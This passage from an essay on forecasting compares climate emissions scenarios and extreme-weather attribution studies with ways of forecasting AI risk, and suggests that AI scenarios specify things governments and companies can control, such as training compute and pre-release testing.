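In 2001 the climatologist Stephen Schneider criticised this practice, arguing that policymakers needed probabilities for the scenarios and would otherwise make up their own. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped to create an earlier set of scenarios, replied that probabilities were inappropriate because emissions depend on human choices. Schneider's worry was justified. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters complained that people treated the highest-emissions scenario as "business as usual" although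 it had become increasingly implausible.

Climate projections follow the counterfactual reading because modellers set the emissions themselves, as with do(A). Suppose deep cuts in emissions would limit warming to 1.5°C if the climate is fairly insensitive and 2.5°C if it is sensitive, and the two are equally likely. If a modeller imposes the cuts, the expected warming is 2.0°C. Now suppose governments make the cuts with probability 80% if the climate is sensitive, because they see worse damage, and 20% if it isn't. Someone who learns only that governments made the cuts should be 80% confident that the climate is sensitive and expect 2.3°C. Comparing worlds where governments made the cuts with worlds where they didn't would therefore make the cuts look less effective than they are.

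The Forecasting Research Institute's scenarios of slow and rapid AI progress are less suitable for guiding policy, because they describe how capable AI becomes, which has many causes. A closer equivalent to an emissions scenario would specify things governments and companies can control, such as the computing power used for training, the tests required before release and the budget for safety research. Experts could then estimate the risk under each scenario without guessing which one governments will choose.

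Researchers can test climate projections even when the assumed emissions turn out to be wrong. Hausfather and colleagues (2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the warming that followed. Ten were consistent with observations, and this rose to 14 after the team corrected for differences between the assumed and actual influences on the climate, such as greenhouse gas levels. The correction separates errors in predicting human behaviour from errors in modelling the climate. Researchers could correct an AI forecast in the same way if it stated its assumptions, but AI has no tested equivalent of the physics that links greenhouse gases to warming. Experts who disagree about the risk under identical policies therefore have no established model to settle the matter.

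### Extreme weather with and without warming

Attribution studies apply the counterfactual reading to weather that has already happened. World Weather Attribution, an international group of scientists, studied the hot, dry and windy conditions behind the Los Angeles fires of January 2025. The group estimated that such conditions now occur about once in 17 years and would occur about once in 23 years in a climate 1.3°C cooler, which means warming made them about 35% more likely. Eight of the 11 climate models it examined also showed an increase. The estimate covers only the weather, and the fires also depended on what ignited them and where people had built houses.

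As with Duane Arnold, the event has already happened, so its probability given what we know is 100%. The one-in-17 figure is the chance of weather at least as extreme in any given year of the present climate. It therefore depends on how researchers define the event, and a different threshold or a larger region could give a different ratio.

Researchers can also hold different facts fixed. One study of the 2010 heatwave in Russia found that its causes were mainly natural, and another found that warming had made such a record much more likely. Friederike Otto and colleagues (2012) showed that both could be right, because the first finding was about how hot this heatwave was and the second was about how often such heatwaves occur. Natural variation accounted for most of the extra heat, but warming had roughly tripled the probability of a heatwave that severe.

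Some AI research already makes this kind of comparison. GovAI's model of bioterrorism, for instance, compares the risk with and without certain AI abilities. Similar studies could estimate how much more likely AI has made a certain kind of cyberattack or fraud. Researchers would have to specify what the world without AI looks like, since attackers might have used other tools and defenders would have lacked AI too. Climate scientists can use long weather records and run their models with less greenhouse gas, but records of attacks that use AI cover only a few years, during which the systems have changed greatly.
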